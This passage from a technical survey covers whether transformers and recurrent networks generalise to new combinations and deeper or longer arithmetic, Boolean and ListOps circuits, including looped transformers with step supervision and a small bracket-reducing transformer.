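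In a later version of the paper, *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang and colleagues report that the number of examples a network needs grows with the number of symbols at the same rate for models of 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They also found that networks have difficulty when a variable affects the answer through more than one path. Writing out intermediate steps reduced the data needed but did not fully solve this problem.

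An experimenter can compute the coverage of a circuit split before training. An earlier section described a split that removes every multiplication of 7 by 8 from the training data, including those of intermediate results. The test problems in that split lie outside the coverage, so a network that solves them must be using something else, such as the fact that 8×7 has the same answer. In formulas with variables, the principle suggests that $(x+y) \cdot x$ will be harder to learn than $(x+y) \cdot z$, because $x$ affects the answer through two paths.

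Arithmetic modulo 10 can also produce misleading evidence. Both (3+2)×4 and (6+4)×4 equal 0, although the brackets evaluate to 5 and 0. Multiplying two values that differ by 5 by the same even digit gives the same result, whereas adding the same digit to both always gives different results. A training set therefore needs to include each fragment in several kinds of context.

The definition applies only to inputs of one fixed length, so exchanging fragments cannot lead from short training expressions to longer test expressions. A network that succeeds on a productive split with longer problems most likely does so by reusing one operation in many places. Chang and colleagues treat this reuse as a separate mechanism, and they deliberately excluded it by using random tables with a different function at each step.

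### How much retraining larger problems require

Davidovich and Ringel propose a criterion for productive generalisation that allows some further training. A transformer first trains on problems up to a size $T_0$. For a larger size $T$, it may train on $C_0 \log(T/T_0)$ more examples, where $C_0$ depends only on the permitted error rate. If it then stays within that error rate at every larger size, it has captured the task. Suppose $T_0$ is 16 leaves and reaching 32 takes 500 new examples. The network may then use a total of 1,000 new examples to reach 64 leaves and 1,500 to reach 128. If the number of examples needed doubled each time, the network would be relearning the task at every size.

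In Davidovich and Ringel's experiments, transformers captured sorting and continuing repeated patterns. On average, they also captured searching for a string of three tokens. The transformers did not capture finding shortest paths in a graph, even with 40 layers, or parsing sentences of a formal grammar. Davidovich and Ringel also prove that infinitely wide transformers cannot capture tasks that take much more than $T^3$ steps to solve for most inputs. Under a further assumption about how wide networks behave, the bound falls to about $T^2$.

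This theory does not rule out capture for evaluating bracketed expressions, because a program can evaluate them in a single pass. It does not guarantee success either, since the bound also permits shortest paths, on which the transformers failed. The criterion is more useful for designing a test. Lee and colleagues' network for decomposing polynomials recovered after retraining on 2% of the original number of examples, but they measured this for only one new range of coefficients. Applying the criterion would require measuring how many examples retraining needs at several increasing sizes.

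### Do size and depth measure difficulty?

Size and depth describe the circuit that the network receives, whereas complexity theorists usually measure a polynomial by the smallest circuit that computes it. Their measure is useless for expressions made only of digits, because each one equals a constant modulo 10, which a single input gate of size 0 can hold. For example, (3+2)×7 has size 4, but modulo 10 it equals 5. The difficulty is in finding the constant, so the size of the given expression is more informative, unless a multiplication by 0 makes most of the expression irrelevant.

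With variables, the two measures can be closer, but they still differ. For example, a network that factors $x \cdot y + x \cdot z$ into $x \cdot (y + z)$ needs less computation than the size label indicates.

Problems of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty depending on the training set. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) tested networks on chains of functions. On chains of two functions, networks that answered directly were almost perfect in some settings and scored near zero in others, depending on whether the test contained combinations equivalent to some in training. Networks that wrote out their steps were more robust but still varied considerably. Size and depth therefore help describe a train-test split, but they don't by themselves predict the score.

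Recent lower bounds on circuit size do not change this. The class VP contains families of polynomials whose degree, number of variables and smallest circuits all grow at most polynomially. VNP also allows sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. It includes the permanent, which is the determinant without the minus signs, so for a matrix with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$ it is $ad + bc$. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a machine-checked proof that VP and VNP differ. As Aaronson explains, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix needs circuits of size at least $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ for some constant $c > 0$, which eventually exceeds every polynomial in $n$. OpenAI's bound has the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3.

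So some explicitly defined polynomials have no small circuits, but they never appear in a benchmark because its generator starts from a circuit small enough to write down. The theorem is also about the best possible circuits for one special family as $n$ grows. It gives no estimate for a random expression with 30 edges, and it doesn't cover what a network can learn from examples.

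## How trained networks perform on new and larger circuits

In theory, a transformer that loops or writes down intermediate results can solve problems that a transformer answering immediately cannot. Experiments are needed to show whether training finds such solutions. Most use small networks trained from scratch on generated problems.

### New combinations of familiar functions

*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) tested systematic generalisation with chains of five functions. Each problem names five functions, which the network has to apply in order to a string of six symbols from an alphabet of ten. In most of the experiments, a function replaces each symbol with another according to a fixed rule, for example turning every 3 into an 8 and every 8 into a 1. Each of the five places in the chain has its own four functions, plus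 the option of leaving the string unchanged. This gives $5^5 = 3{,}125$ chains, all of the same length.

They trained 12-layer transformers on 100,000 examples that used only some of these chains. In one version of the data, each example ended with the final string alone. In the other, it also contained the string after every function, and the network had to write out these strings itself during the test. The table gives the share of symbols the network got right, averaged over all 3,125 chains. The last column gives the expected score for a network that has memorised its training chains and guesses on all the others, getting 10% of their symbols right. A dash means there is no reported score.

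| Chains in training | Writing out the steps | Answering directly | Memorising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75% | – | 11% |
| 50 | 98% | – | 11% |
| 100 | 100% | 9% | 13% |
| 500 | – | 21% | 24% |
| 1,000 | – | 38% | 39% |
| 2,000 | – | 66% | 68% |

When the steps were written out, training on 100 chains was enough for the network to solve all 3,125. Without them, the network never scored higher than it would have by memorising, so even the 66% is not evidence that it generalised. A lack of layers doesn't explain this, because Ramesh and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer per function can solve such chains directly. Suitable weights therefore exist, but training did not find them.

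Direct answers did work for problems in which one function replaces symbols and another rearranges them. With 25 functions of each type, there are 625 pairs. A network trained on 250 of them scored 99% on the full set, where memorising would give 46%. Ramesh and colleagues suspect this works because one function affects the symbols' values and the other their positions. The two functions also give the same output in either order, so the network never has to feed the output of one into the other. This makes these pairs an easier test than a chain of five replacements.

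Even with the steps written out, what the network learned about a function remained tied to the function's place in the chain. After training on 100 chains, it scored 100% when every function was in its usual place. When one function came from the set for another place, the score fell to 11%, about chance. In Hadley's terms, this is weak systematicity without strong systematicity. The training data contained every function, but nothing in them showed that a function does the same thing in a different place. When the training set instead combined the individual functions with 10 ordinary chains and 100 chains that had functions in unusual places, the network scored between 48% and 68% on chains of five with displaced functions. Training only on individual functions, the counterpart of training only on circuits of depth 1, gave 14% on ordinary chains.

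### Earlier tests of length and depth

Tests on larger problems have a longer history. *ListOps* (Nangia and Bowman, 2018) introduced the nested-list task mentioned earlier, in which a network finds the maximum, minimum, median or last digit of the sum of each list. Its 90,000 training problems and 10,000 test problems came from the same generator, so the benchmark tested whether a network could find the nested structure but not whether it could handle deeper nesting. An ordinary LSTM scored 74.4%, and a tree LSTM given the correct structure scored 98.7%. Two networks that had to work out the structure themselves scored 64.8% and 61.0%, below the ordinary LSTM. The network in *Ordered Memory* (2019) reached 99.9%, and the trees it built matched the correct ones.

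In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 40 tokens and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. On bracketed modular arithmetic, where guessing gives 20%, the best of ten training runs scored 32.5% for the transformer and 59.2% for the LSTM. A simple recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates its internal state, scored 41.3%, and the same network with an added stack scored 96.1%. A stack is a memory in which only the most recently stored item is accessible, which is what brackets require. When Delétang and colleagues inspected this network, they found it stored the current result at each opening bracket and retrieved it at the closing one.

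The transformer also did poorly on modular arithmetic without brackets, scoring 24.2%, while all the recurrent networks scored 100%. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the cause is its position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's place in the input. Longer inputs contain positions that never occurred in training, and on another task the transformer's internal values at length 150 looked completely different from those at length 40.

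Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Neural Data Router*, tested networks on expressions that were deeper than those in training but within the same length limit. The expressions were bracketed additions and multiplications modulo 10, with depths up to 5 in training and depths of 7 and 8 in testing. They limited every expression to 50 tokens, which allows at most 12 operators.

One modified transformer adds a "copy gate", which lets a position keep its contents unchanged until its inputs are ready, and "geometric attention", which gives the nearest matching token priority over more distant ones. It has enough layers for the deepest test problems, and all the layers share the same weights. This network scored 98%, compared with 47% for a standard transformer and 77% for one that encoded the distances between tokens instead of their absolute positions. Training used only the final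 answers as targets.

The weaker networks' scores may overstate their ability to solve deep problems. In a random chain of additions and multiplications modulo 10, the top five levels contain factors whose product ends in 0 in about 34% of cases. The lower levels then have no effect on the answer, so a problem labelled as depth 8 may require five levels of computation or fewer. ListOps problems can also be easier than their depth suggests, because the maximum of a list that contains a 9 is 9 whatever else the list contains. Csordás and colleagues made sure that problems in their version of ListOps required computation down to the labelled depth, but they describe the arithmetic expressions only as randomly generated. On their version of ListOps, their network scored 99% at depths 7 and 8, and the two other transformers scored 74% and 79%.

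### Graphs that reuse results

All of these expressions are trees. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used circuits in which several later calculations can share one result. It measured size by the number of nodes, each of which is an input or a calculated value. The generator draws a random graph without cycles, gives each node one of 128 names, and assigns each input a number from 0 to 22. Every other node adds, subtracts or multiplies earlier values modulo 23. A node can contain more than one operation, and in the published examples the operations run from left to right, so $2 + 10 \times 14$ means $12 \times 14$, which is 7 modulo 23.

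The following instance has five nodes:

```
   a = 20        b = 6
        \        /   \
         \      /     \
        c = a + b      \
         /      \       \
        |        \      |
        |       d = b × c
         \        /
         e = c − d
```

The network receives the graph as a list of equations: 20 → a, 6 → b, a + b → c, b × c → d, c − d → e. It must find the value of every node, and the answer counts as correct only if every value is right. The natural method is to solve the graph one level at a time.

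| Pass | New values |
|---|---|
| 1 | $a = 20$ and $b = 6$ |
| 2 | $c = 20 + 6 = 26$, which is 3 modulo 23 |
| 3 | $d = 6 \times 3 = 18$ |
| 4 | $e = 3 - 18 = -15$, which is 8 modulo 23 |

Both $d$ and $e$ use $c$. Written as a formula, $e$ would be $(a+b) - b \times (a+b)$, with $a+b$ computed twice. The depth is 3, but there are 4 passes because the first only reads in the inputs.

Altabaa and colleagues trained networks on graphs with up to 32 nodes and tested them on graphs with up to 128. Networks that answered directly failed on all but small graphs, even within the training range. Networks trained with chain-of-thought, which learned to write out each equation, its numbers and its result in turn, scored almost perfectly on graphs with up to 32 nodes. The best of these still did well at about 40 nodes, but accuracy fell quickly on larger graphs.

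Rare mistakes adding up would not explain such a fall. If the error rate per node were constant, a network that solves 99% of 32-node graphs should still solve about 96% of 128-node graphs. Some networks copied the equations correctly but got the values wrong, so arithmetic was a common source of error. Position encoding also mattered, as the network that reached 40 nodes had none and those with an encoding failed on anything larger than the training graphs.

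Variable names may have added to the difficulty. The generator is described as drawing names at random from the full set of 128, but the one complete chain-of-thought example for 32 nodes uses exactly $x_0$ to $x_{31}$. If all the training graphs were like this, every larger graph would contain names that the network had never seen, and the split would be unfair. The good results at 40 nodes suggest that the training graphs were not all like this, since the 40-node graphs would also have contained unfamiliar names.

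### Four changes to the transformer

Altabaa and colleagues then made four changes, which together gave near-perfect scores at every size they tested.

The first was a loop in which the experimenters set the number of passes in proportion to the depth of the graph, so the network doesn't control when the loop stops. With more passes for deeper graphs, the network can do more computation in testing than it did in training.

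The second was step supervision. After each pass, a simple readout predicts the value of every node from the network's internal state, and training compares these predictions with the correct values. Let $d_i$ be the depth of node $i$, with inputs at depth 0, let $v_i$ be its correct value, and let $\hat{v}_i^{(t)}$ be the prediction after pass $t$. With $T$ passes, training minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \; \sum_{i:\, d_i < t} \ell\big(\hat{v}_i^{(t)}, v_i\big),$$

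where $\ell$ measures the error of a prediction. In the five-node example, errors in $a$ and $b$ count from the first pass, errors in $c$ from the second, and an error in $e$ only in the fourth. The formula therefore tells the network not only the intermediate results but also when each is due. The small transformer of Ito and colleagues, which the next section describes, works level by level too.

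The third change was to make the intermediate states discrete. In an ordinary loop, the list of numbers at each position goes straight into the next pass, and small inaccuracies build up. Here the network reduces each position to four labels after every pass: the type of token, the variable's name, the operation and the value. It keeps only the most likely option for each label and encodes these labels afresh to start the next pass. If a value is almost certainly 3 after the second pass, the third pass starts with exactly 3. Because the states are labels, the trainers can also supply the correct ones at the start of any pass, which makes training more efficient.

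The fourth was practice in correcting errors. During training, the program occasionally replaced some of the stored values with wrong ones, so the network had to learn to recompute values it had apparently finished with. This helped when the repeated block had four layers, but brought no significant improvement when it had two. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that more layers are needed because each pass has to repair earlier mistakes before it can do its own calculation.

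| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct answers | Fails on all but small graphs |
| Direct answers with a loop | Slightly better, but also fails on all but small graphs |
| Chain of thought | Near-perfect up to 32 nodes, good at about 40, then a rapid fall |
| Loop and step supervision | Better than chain of thought, with a slow decline as graphs grow |
| Loop, step supervision and discrete states | Significantly better on large graphs |
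| All four changes | Near-perfect up to 128 nodes |

The last three rows add one change at a time. They show that discrete states help a network that already has a loop and step supervision, and that error correction helps further. The effect of step supervision is harder to isolate. The looped network trained on direct answers lacked step supervision but also used a fixed number of passes (four in the best version), and either could have caused its failure. Step supervision is clearly not sufficient, since chain-of-thought training also shows the network every intermediate result, and those networks failed well before 128 nodes.

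### What the trained network does with an equation

To find out how the network solves a graph, Altabaa and colleagues examined a simpler version trained only on additions. It had a loop of two layers with discrete states, but was not trained to correct errors. They chose the best of several training runs, which solved 99.98% of the test graphs.

Researchers added an extra equation with three variables to the end of a graph and changed one thing at a time. Replacing the first variable's name changed the output of only some attention heads at the position where the result belongs. Other heads responded to the second or third variable. An analysis of the weights showed that these heads mainly passed on names, not values. The first layer therefore collects the names of the variables in an equation.

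The second-layer heads responded in the same way to changes in the variables' values. They use the collected names to find where each variable was calculated earlier in the text and copy its value. This lookup depends on names and relative positions within an equation, so it works equally well in longer texts.

The feed-forward network in the second layer then adds the three values. It represents them as waves, which one can picture as hands on a clock with 23 marks. Adding two numbers means adding the angles of the hands, and a sum of 23 brings the hand back to the start, so the remainder takes care of itself. For values $x$, $y$ and $z$, the network computes terms of the form

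$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k (x+y+z)}{23} + \varphi\right)$$

for several whole numbers $k$, each with its own shift $\varphi$, and reads the answer from their combination.

In a test with 23,000 graphs of 128 nodes, Altabaa and colleagues found 40 errors. The addition was wrong in 30 cases, the first layer attended to the wrong place in 9, and the second layer copied the wrong value in 1. They also gave the network more passes than it needed. Once it had solved an equation, its attention to the variables became unfocused and it carried the old value forward, so it could not correct a mistake. Their training data had never required it to, so they added wrong values in the full version.

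This is good evidence that the network looks up values and combines them rather than relying on statistical clues about the answer. But the evidence covers only additions in a single successful run, and how the networks multiply is still unexplained.

### Learning arithmetic on long numbers

Every number in these graphs is a single token, so calculations can get longer but numbers cannot. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025) studies the opposite case, where each problem has only two numbers but they can be thousands of digits long.

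The training examples come from an expert program that calculates on a grid. At each step it reads the symbol in one square, writes a symbol there, and either stays or moves to a neighbouring square. The program also has an internal state, which it can use to store a carry, for instance. A small recurrent network receives the symbol in the current square and learns to predict what the expert will write and where it will go next, without access to the expert's internal state. In testing, the network carries out its own moves on the grid.

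| Task | Training examples | Longest training numbers | Longest numbers tested without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 20 | 3 digits | 3,850 digits |
| Decimal addition | 225 | 3 digits | 2,450 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 750 | 5 digits | 600 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 180 digits |

Papazov and colleagues stopped at these lengths because they ran out of computer memory. At each length they tried ten random pairs of numbers and every pair in which each number repeats a single digit, such as 777 and 333, for a total of only 14 problems in binary addition and 110 in decimal. But each problem is a demanding test, because adding two 3,850-digit binary numbers takes about 30 million moves.

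Twenty examples are enough because a small table describes the expert's behaviour completely. The expert for binary addition has 12 internal states and works with 4 symbols (0, 1, + and a blank), so the table has 48 entries. The training examples contain up to 70 moves each, and most entries that matter will occur repeatedly. Inferring the hidden states is the difficult part, but the network had some help because its internal state had exactly as many dimensions as the expert had states. Once the network has reproduced the table, the length of the numbers makes no difference.

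Papazov and colleagues compare their results with those of the Neural GPU, a network by Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever that learned binary arithmetic from answers alone. It needed about 200,000 examples with numbers of up to 20 digits. A few of the trained networks then worked on random numbers with 2,000 digits, but every trained network failed on some highly regular problems with only a few digits. So a network can generalise to much longer numbers without training on the steps of a calculation, but in this comparison the network trained on the steps was more reliable and needed far fewer examples. The two networks also differ in design, which may explain part of the difference.

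### How much of the algorithm the training supplied

The successful networks received very different amounts of help, some of it in the training data and some in their design.

| Network | Shown in training besides the final answer | Built in or set by the experimenters |
|---|---|---|
| Delétang and colleagues' stack network | Nothing | A stack |
| Csordás and colleagues' transformer | Nothing | Shared layers, copy gate, preference for the nearest match |
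| Ramesh and colleagues' transformer | The string after each function | Nothing specific to the task |
| Altabaa and colleagues' transformer | Each node's value and the pass in which it is due | A loop, discrete labels, the number of passes |
| Papazov and colleagues' network | Every symbol written and every move | A grid, the number of internal states |

Csordás and colleagues showed that a network can handle expressions at least two or three levels deeper than those in training without being given any intermediate results. But the researchers designed the network to suit what evaluating a nested expression requires. Shared layers, for instance, make the same operation available at every step. The network still had to learn how to use these features, but the researchers had already worked out that they would be useful.

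Ramesh and colleagues' experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of written steps, because the network and the chains were the same in both versions. But writing out the steps both shows the network the intermediate strings in training and gives it more computation in testing. To separate these effects, one could have the network write as many blank symbols before answering as the written steps contain, which would provide the extra computation without revealing the steps.

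In Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, the training signal determined the order in which to solve the nodes, and the experimenters set how many times to repeat the block. The network learned how to find a node's inputs and combine them modulo 23. Near-perfect scores at 128 nodes are strong evidence that it learned this step well enough to repeat it many times, but they are not evidence that a network would discover the level-by-level method if it saw only problems and answers.

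Testing that would require a network with the same loop and the same depth-dependent number of passes, but trained only on the final values. Discrete states would make such a network difficult to train. Training normally works by tracing how a small change in the weights would affect the error in the answer, but a small change usually leaves the most likely label the same, so it has no effect on the next pass. Step supervision avoids this problem by training each pass on its own correct values.

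## A small transformer that reduces circuits one level at a time

Discrete states make a network hard to train, but Ito and colleagues (2026) successfully trained one without showing it the intermediate results of a problem. Their transformer has a single layer, which evaluates the most deeply nested brackets in an expression and replaces them with their values. It applies this layer repeatedly until no brackets remain. An earlier paper, *Specifying exact circuit algorithms in universal transformers*, had set the weights of such networks by hand and left open whether training could find them. Ito and colleagues prove that a version with hand-set weights evaluates every Boolean expression correctly, then train versions with random starting weights on problems of depths 1 and 2.

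### One expression, two passes

The example is ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)), where 1 means true and 0 means false. Boolean expressions are a convenient starting point because they need only seven kinds of token: the two brackets, 1, 0, AND, OR and NOT. The network represents each token as a list of seven numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest are 0. The lists for all positions form a matrix $X^{(t)}$, where $t$ is the number of passes so far.

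Each pass begins with the running bracket count described earlier. A diagonal matrix $G$ holds the value of each kind of token (1, −1 or 0), and a triangular matrix of ones, $L$, computes the totals:

$$A_1 = L X^{(t)} G \mathbf{1}, \qquad A_2 = -L^{\top} X^{(t)} G \mathbf{1}, \qquad G = \operatorname{diag}(1, -1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and multiplying by it sums each row. $A_1$ counts from the left, and $A_2$ counts from the right with the signs reversed. The mask $P$ marks every position where the larger of the two totals equals the highest total in the whole expression. The network needs both directions because the total from the left has already dropped at a closing bracket, and the total from the right has already dropped at an opening bracket.

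| Token | ( | ( | 1 | OR | 0 | ) | AND | ( | NOT | 0 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total from the left | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total from the right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Group | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After the first pass | ( | · | · | 1 | · | · | AND | · | 1 | · | · | ) |

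The two runs of 1s in the mask mark the subexpressions (1 OR 0) and (NOT 0). Each change from 0 to 1 begins a new subexpression, so a running count of these changes gives each one its own number. The network can then work on all of them at once without mixing them up.

Within each group $c$, attention sends the operands to their operator:

$$H_c = Q_c K_c^{\top} X_c, \qquad Q_c = X_c W_Q, \qquad K_c = X_c W_K.$$

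The entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are all 0 or 1, and they determine which kinds of token pass their contents to which others. In the hand-set version, only operators receive contents, from their operands and themselves. The position of OR therefore holds the sum of the lists for 1, 0 and OR, which is a count of one 1, one 0 and one OR. The position of NOT holds one 0 and one NOT. Ordinary attention would take a weighted average, but this version adds, which preserves the counts but not the order of the operands.

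A small feed-forward network then looks up the value that belongs to each count. Because order makes no difference, there are only eight cases: three pairs of operands each for AND and OR, and two single operands for NOT. Both counts in the example give 1. The network writes these values at the positions of OR and NOT and blanks out the rest of each group. The last step keeps everything outside the mask as it was:

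$$X^{(t+1)} = (1 - P) \odot X^{(t)} + P \odot Y^{(t)},$$

where $Y^{(t)}$ is the output of the lookup and $\odot$ multiplies each position by its value in the mask.

In the second pass, only the outer brackets are left, so the mask covers the whole sequence. The blanks contribute nothing, and the position of AND collects two 1s and an AND, which the lookup maps to 1. No brackets are left after this pass, so all the totals are 0 and the network stops, having made two passes for an expression of depth 2.

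### The two theorems

By the first theorem, if $X^{(t)}$ is a valid expression that still contains brackets, a single pass produces an expression $X^{(t+1)}$ with the same value and a depth exactly one less. The proof follows the steps of the example. The mask selects only the deepest subexpressions, the grouping keeps them separate, and the lookup gives each its correct value. Replacing a subexpression with its value does not change the value of the whole expression. The depth falls by one because the pass removes all the brackets at the deepest level and leaves the others in place.

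The second theorem is that an expression of depth $d$ becomes its value after $d$ passes. This follows by induction, applying the first theorem $d$ times.

Because the rule selects only the deepest brackets, a subexpression is sometimes evaluated later than it could be. In (((1 OR 0) AND 1) OR (NOT 0)), the network could evaluate NOT 0 in the first pass but does so in the second. This delay adds no passes, since the longest path needs three anyway. The number of passes grows with the expression, so the limit for transformers of fixed depth does not apply. Each pass takes time roughly proportional to the number of tokens $n$, so an expression of depth $d$ takes about $n \cdot d$ in total. The worst case is a chain of operations, whose depth can reach $n/3$ because each level needs at least two brackets and an operator.

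The proof assumes that every operation in the input has its own brackets and that the order of the operands does not matter. It also needs a lookup that is right in every case. For the hand-set version, Ito and colleagues trained the feed-forward network on the eight Boolean cases, though they point out that a fixed table would also work. The same argument works for any task with finitely many cases. Addition and multiplication modulo 10 together have 110 cases, 55 unordered pairs of digits for each operator.

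### Training on depths 1 and 2

In the learned versions, the bracket values in $G$, the two attention matrices and the feed-forward network start with random values. Ito and colleagues trained ten such models on each of three tasks: Boolean expressions, arithmetic modulo 10, and a form of ListOps whose operators take two or three inputs. The table breaks down the number of weights, which depends on the task's number of token types and the size of the feed-forward network.

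| Task | Kinds of token | Bracket values | Attention weights | Lookup weights | Total | Runs that converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 7 | 7 | 56 | 217 | 280 | 9 of 10 |
| Arithmetic modulo 10 | 14 | 14 | 84 | 826 | 924 | 10 of 10 |
| ListOps | 16 | 16 | 160 | 4,240 | 4,416 | 9 of 10 |

Most of the weights therefore store one-step results. ListOps needs the largest lookup table because its four operators, each applied to up to three digits, give 1,100 cases even when the order of the digits is ignored.

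The network gets each bracket value by rounding an ordinary adjustable number to −1, 0 or 1. It also rounds the attention weights to 0 or 1, and rounds the tokens in a similar way after each pass. Rounding causes a problem for training, which Ito and colleagues get around with a standard method called the straight-through estimator. The network computes its answer with the rounded values, but the training program adjusts the underlying numbers as if there had been no rounding. They also tried Gumbel-Softmax, another common method, which replaces hard choices with noisy soft ones, but training became much less stable.

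During training, the number of passes equals the depth of the problem, and the program compares only the final sequence with a target. The target has the answer at the position of the outermost operator and blanks everywhere else. The transformer therefore gets no intermediate results for problems of depth 2, but it can learn what a single pass should do from problems of depth 1. Each round of training starts with depth 1 alone and then mixes both depths.

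Training only on depth-1 expressions would not force the network to distinguish brackets from other tokens. If all the bracket values were 0, every running total would be 0 and the mask would cover the whole expression. That mask is correct at depth 1, where there is only one operation, but at depth 2 it would group two or three operations together.

The Boolean training set, like the arithmetic one, contains every expression of depths 1 and 2, but there are only 300 of them. The ListOps set contains all 4,400 problems of depth 1 and, in each round, 8,800 new random problems of depth 2. All three sets are balanced by answer. Training a network took at most two hours on a MacBook.

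Ito and colleagues then tested the networks on depths 3 to 30, with 100 problems at each depth. Accuracy was 100% on all three tasks. The longest test problem had 41,389 tokens, and memory limits prevented them from going deeper. One can recognise the failed Boolean and ListOps runs from their training error alone, so they do not make the result less impressive.

These scores are strong evidence that the lookup is exact. An average arithmetic problem of depth 30 has more than 2,000 operations, so one wrong entry among the 110 would probably have made some answers wrong, even if multiplications by 0 cancelled many of the mistakes. In the converged networks, the bracket values matched the hand-set ones exactly, but the attention weights often differed.

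### How less specialised networks did

Full brackets might make the problems easy for any network that can loop. To test this, Ito and colleagues trained ordinary looped transformers on the same expressions for the same number of rounds. These networks have no stopping rule, so the researchers gave each one the correct number of passes in the test. They tried three position encodings: a learned list of numbers for each position; RoPE, which rotates the attention vectors by an angle that depends on position; and FIRE, which learns how attention should depend on distance. They did five runs with each encoding, and the table includes only the runs that reached at least 95% on both training depths.

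| Task and encoding | Runs that fitted | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, learned | 1 of 5 | 100% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Arithmetic, RoPE | 1 of 5 | 73% | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| Arithmetic, FIRE | 1 of 5 | 100% | 23% | 13% | 3% |
| Boolean, learned | 5 of 5 | 100% | 55% | 50% | 48% |
| Boolean, RoPE | 5 of 5 | 98% | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Boolean, FIRE | 3 of 5 | 100% | 61% | 48% | 44% |
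| ListOps, learned | 1 of 5 | 98% | 37% | 12% | 7% |
| ListOps, RoPE | 1 of 5 | 100% | 43% | 15% | 8% |
| ListOps, FIRE | 1 of 5 | 97% | 38% | 20% | 12% |

Chance is 50% for Boolean expressions and 10% for the other two tasks. On arithmetic at depth 3, none of the networks did better than the score expected from always answering 0. The ListOps scores at depth 3 are above chance, but a network could achieve part of this gain by using only the outermost operator, since a maximum is usually high and a minimum low.

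In the table, the RoPE network for arithmetic scored only 73% at depth 2, despite the 95% rule. A different mix of problems could explain this, because expressions with four leaves make up 91% of all depth-2 expressions but only 16% of the test problems. A network that solved every expression with four leaves and 68% of those with three would score about 97% across all depth-2 expressions and 73% on the test problems. The Boolean scores of 27% and 12% are harder to explain, because guessing would give 50%. Either these networks were systematically wrong or they often produced something other than a truth value. Ito and colleagues don't explain these scores.

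The paper claims only that every run of an ordinary looped transformer that fit the training depths failed on deeper problems. It does not claim that these transformers can't fit the training depths, because most of the arithmetic and ListOps runs had not finished converging when the training budget ran out. Even the narrower claim rests on one run per encoding for arithmetic and ListOps. The runs also used the small network's learning rate and number of rounds, which may not suit a network with ordinary attention.

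The training problems may have been an even greater handicap. This baseline comes from *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), in which Fan, Du and colleagues trained looped transformers on many lengths, up to about 20 digits, and gave longer problems more passes. As with the small transformer, they supplied only final answers and the right number of passes. After training on up to 20 digits, their network could decide almost perfectly whether a string of more than 40 digits contained an odd number of 1s. They argue that a network learns a reusable step because some problems require the answer after $T$ passes and others after $T - 1$. Training only on depths 1 and 2 gives the network just two numbers of passes to learn from. Fan and colleagues also used no position encoding and fed the original input back in at every pass.

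Training on more depths does not always help a transformer without such features. In *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), an eight-layer transformer with 11.9 million weights was trained on ListOps problems of depths 1 to 5 to give the value of every operation. It got 99.6% of problems entirely right at depth 5 and 33.0% at depth 6.

### CRvNN, a network that merges neighbours

The other comparison is with CRvNN, a network designed for nested expressions that Ray Chowdhury and Caragea introduced in *Modeling Hierarchical Structures with Continuous Recursive Neural Networks* (2021). It repeatedly merges neighbouring items and has to learn which ones to merge. Every position starts with an "existential probability" of 1. In each pass, the network gives each position a probability of merging into its nearest remaining neighbour on the right, and a position that has merged loses its existential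 probability. For $(x_1, (x_2, x_3))$, the first pass should merge $x_2$ into $x_3$, and the second should merge $x_1$ into the result. The network stops when only the last position still exists.

CRvNN works similarly to the small transformer, but its decisions are graded. For example, a position can be 90% merged, so the network can be trained without straight-through estimators. CRvNN also has to learn to determine the order of operations, because it has no built-in rule for brackets.

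Ito and colleagues trained five CRvNNs on ListOps problems of depths 1 and 2. The networks averaged 96% at depth 2, 67% at depth 3, 43% at depth 4, 30% at depth 5 and 17% at depth 10. Each had 521,611 weights, about 118 times as many as the small transformer for the same task. (Ito and colleagues put the ratio at roughly 500.)

CRvNN does far better with deeper training problems. In *Beam Tree Recursive Cells* (2023), it scored 99.9% on depths 8 to 10 after training on 100,000 ListOps problems of up to depth 6. *On the Design Space Between Transformers and Recursive Neural Nets* (Ray Chowdhury and Caragea, 2024) reports that with a million training problems, it reached 100% on those depths and 99.4% on problems of 900 to 1,000 tokens. The decline in the other experiment is therefore not an inherent limit of the network. It seems that CRvNN needs training on more than two levels of nesting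 to learn when to merge, while two levels are enough for the small transformer because of its bracket rule.

Small inaccuracies that build up from pass to pass may account for some of the decline. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, studied this in a simplified looped transformer that predicts which points of a graph are connected. Training leaves a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which scales the information about the graph by $\gamma^{(3^t - 1)/2}$ after $t$ passes. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, this is 0.88 after three passes but only 0.03 after six. Extra passes help at first because they spread information further, but eventually the network predicts connections that don't exist. In one example, a network trained with three passes on paths of 4 points handled paths of 16 points perfectly after six passes, but not after fewer or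 more.

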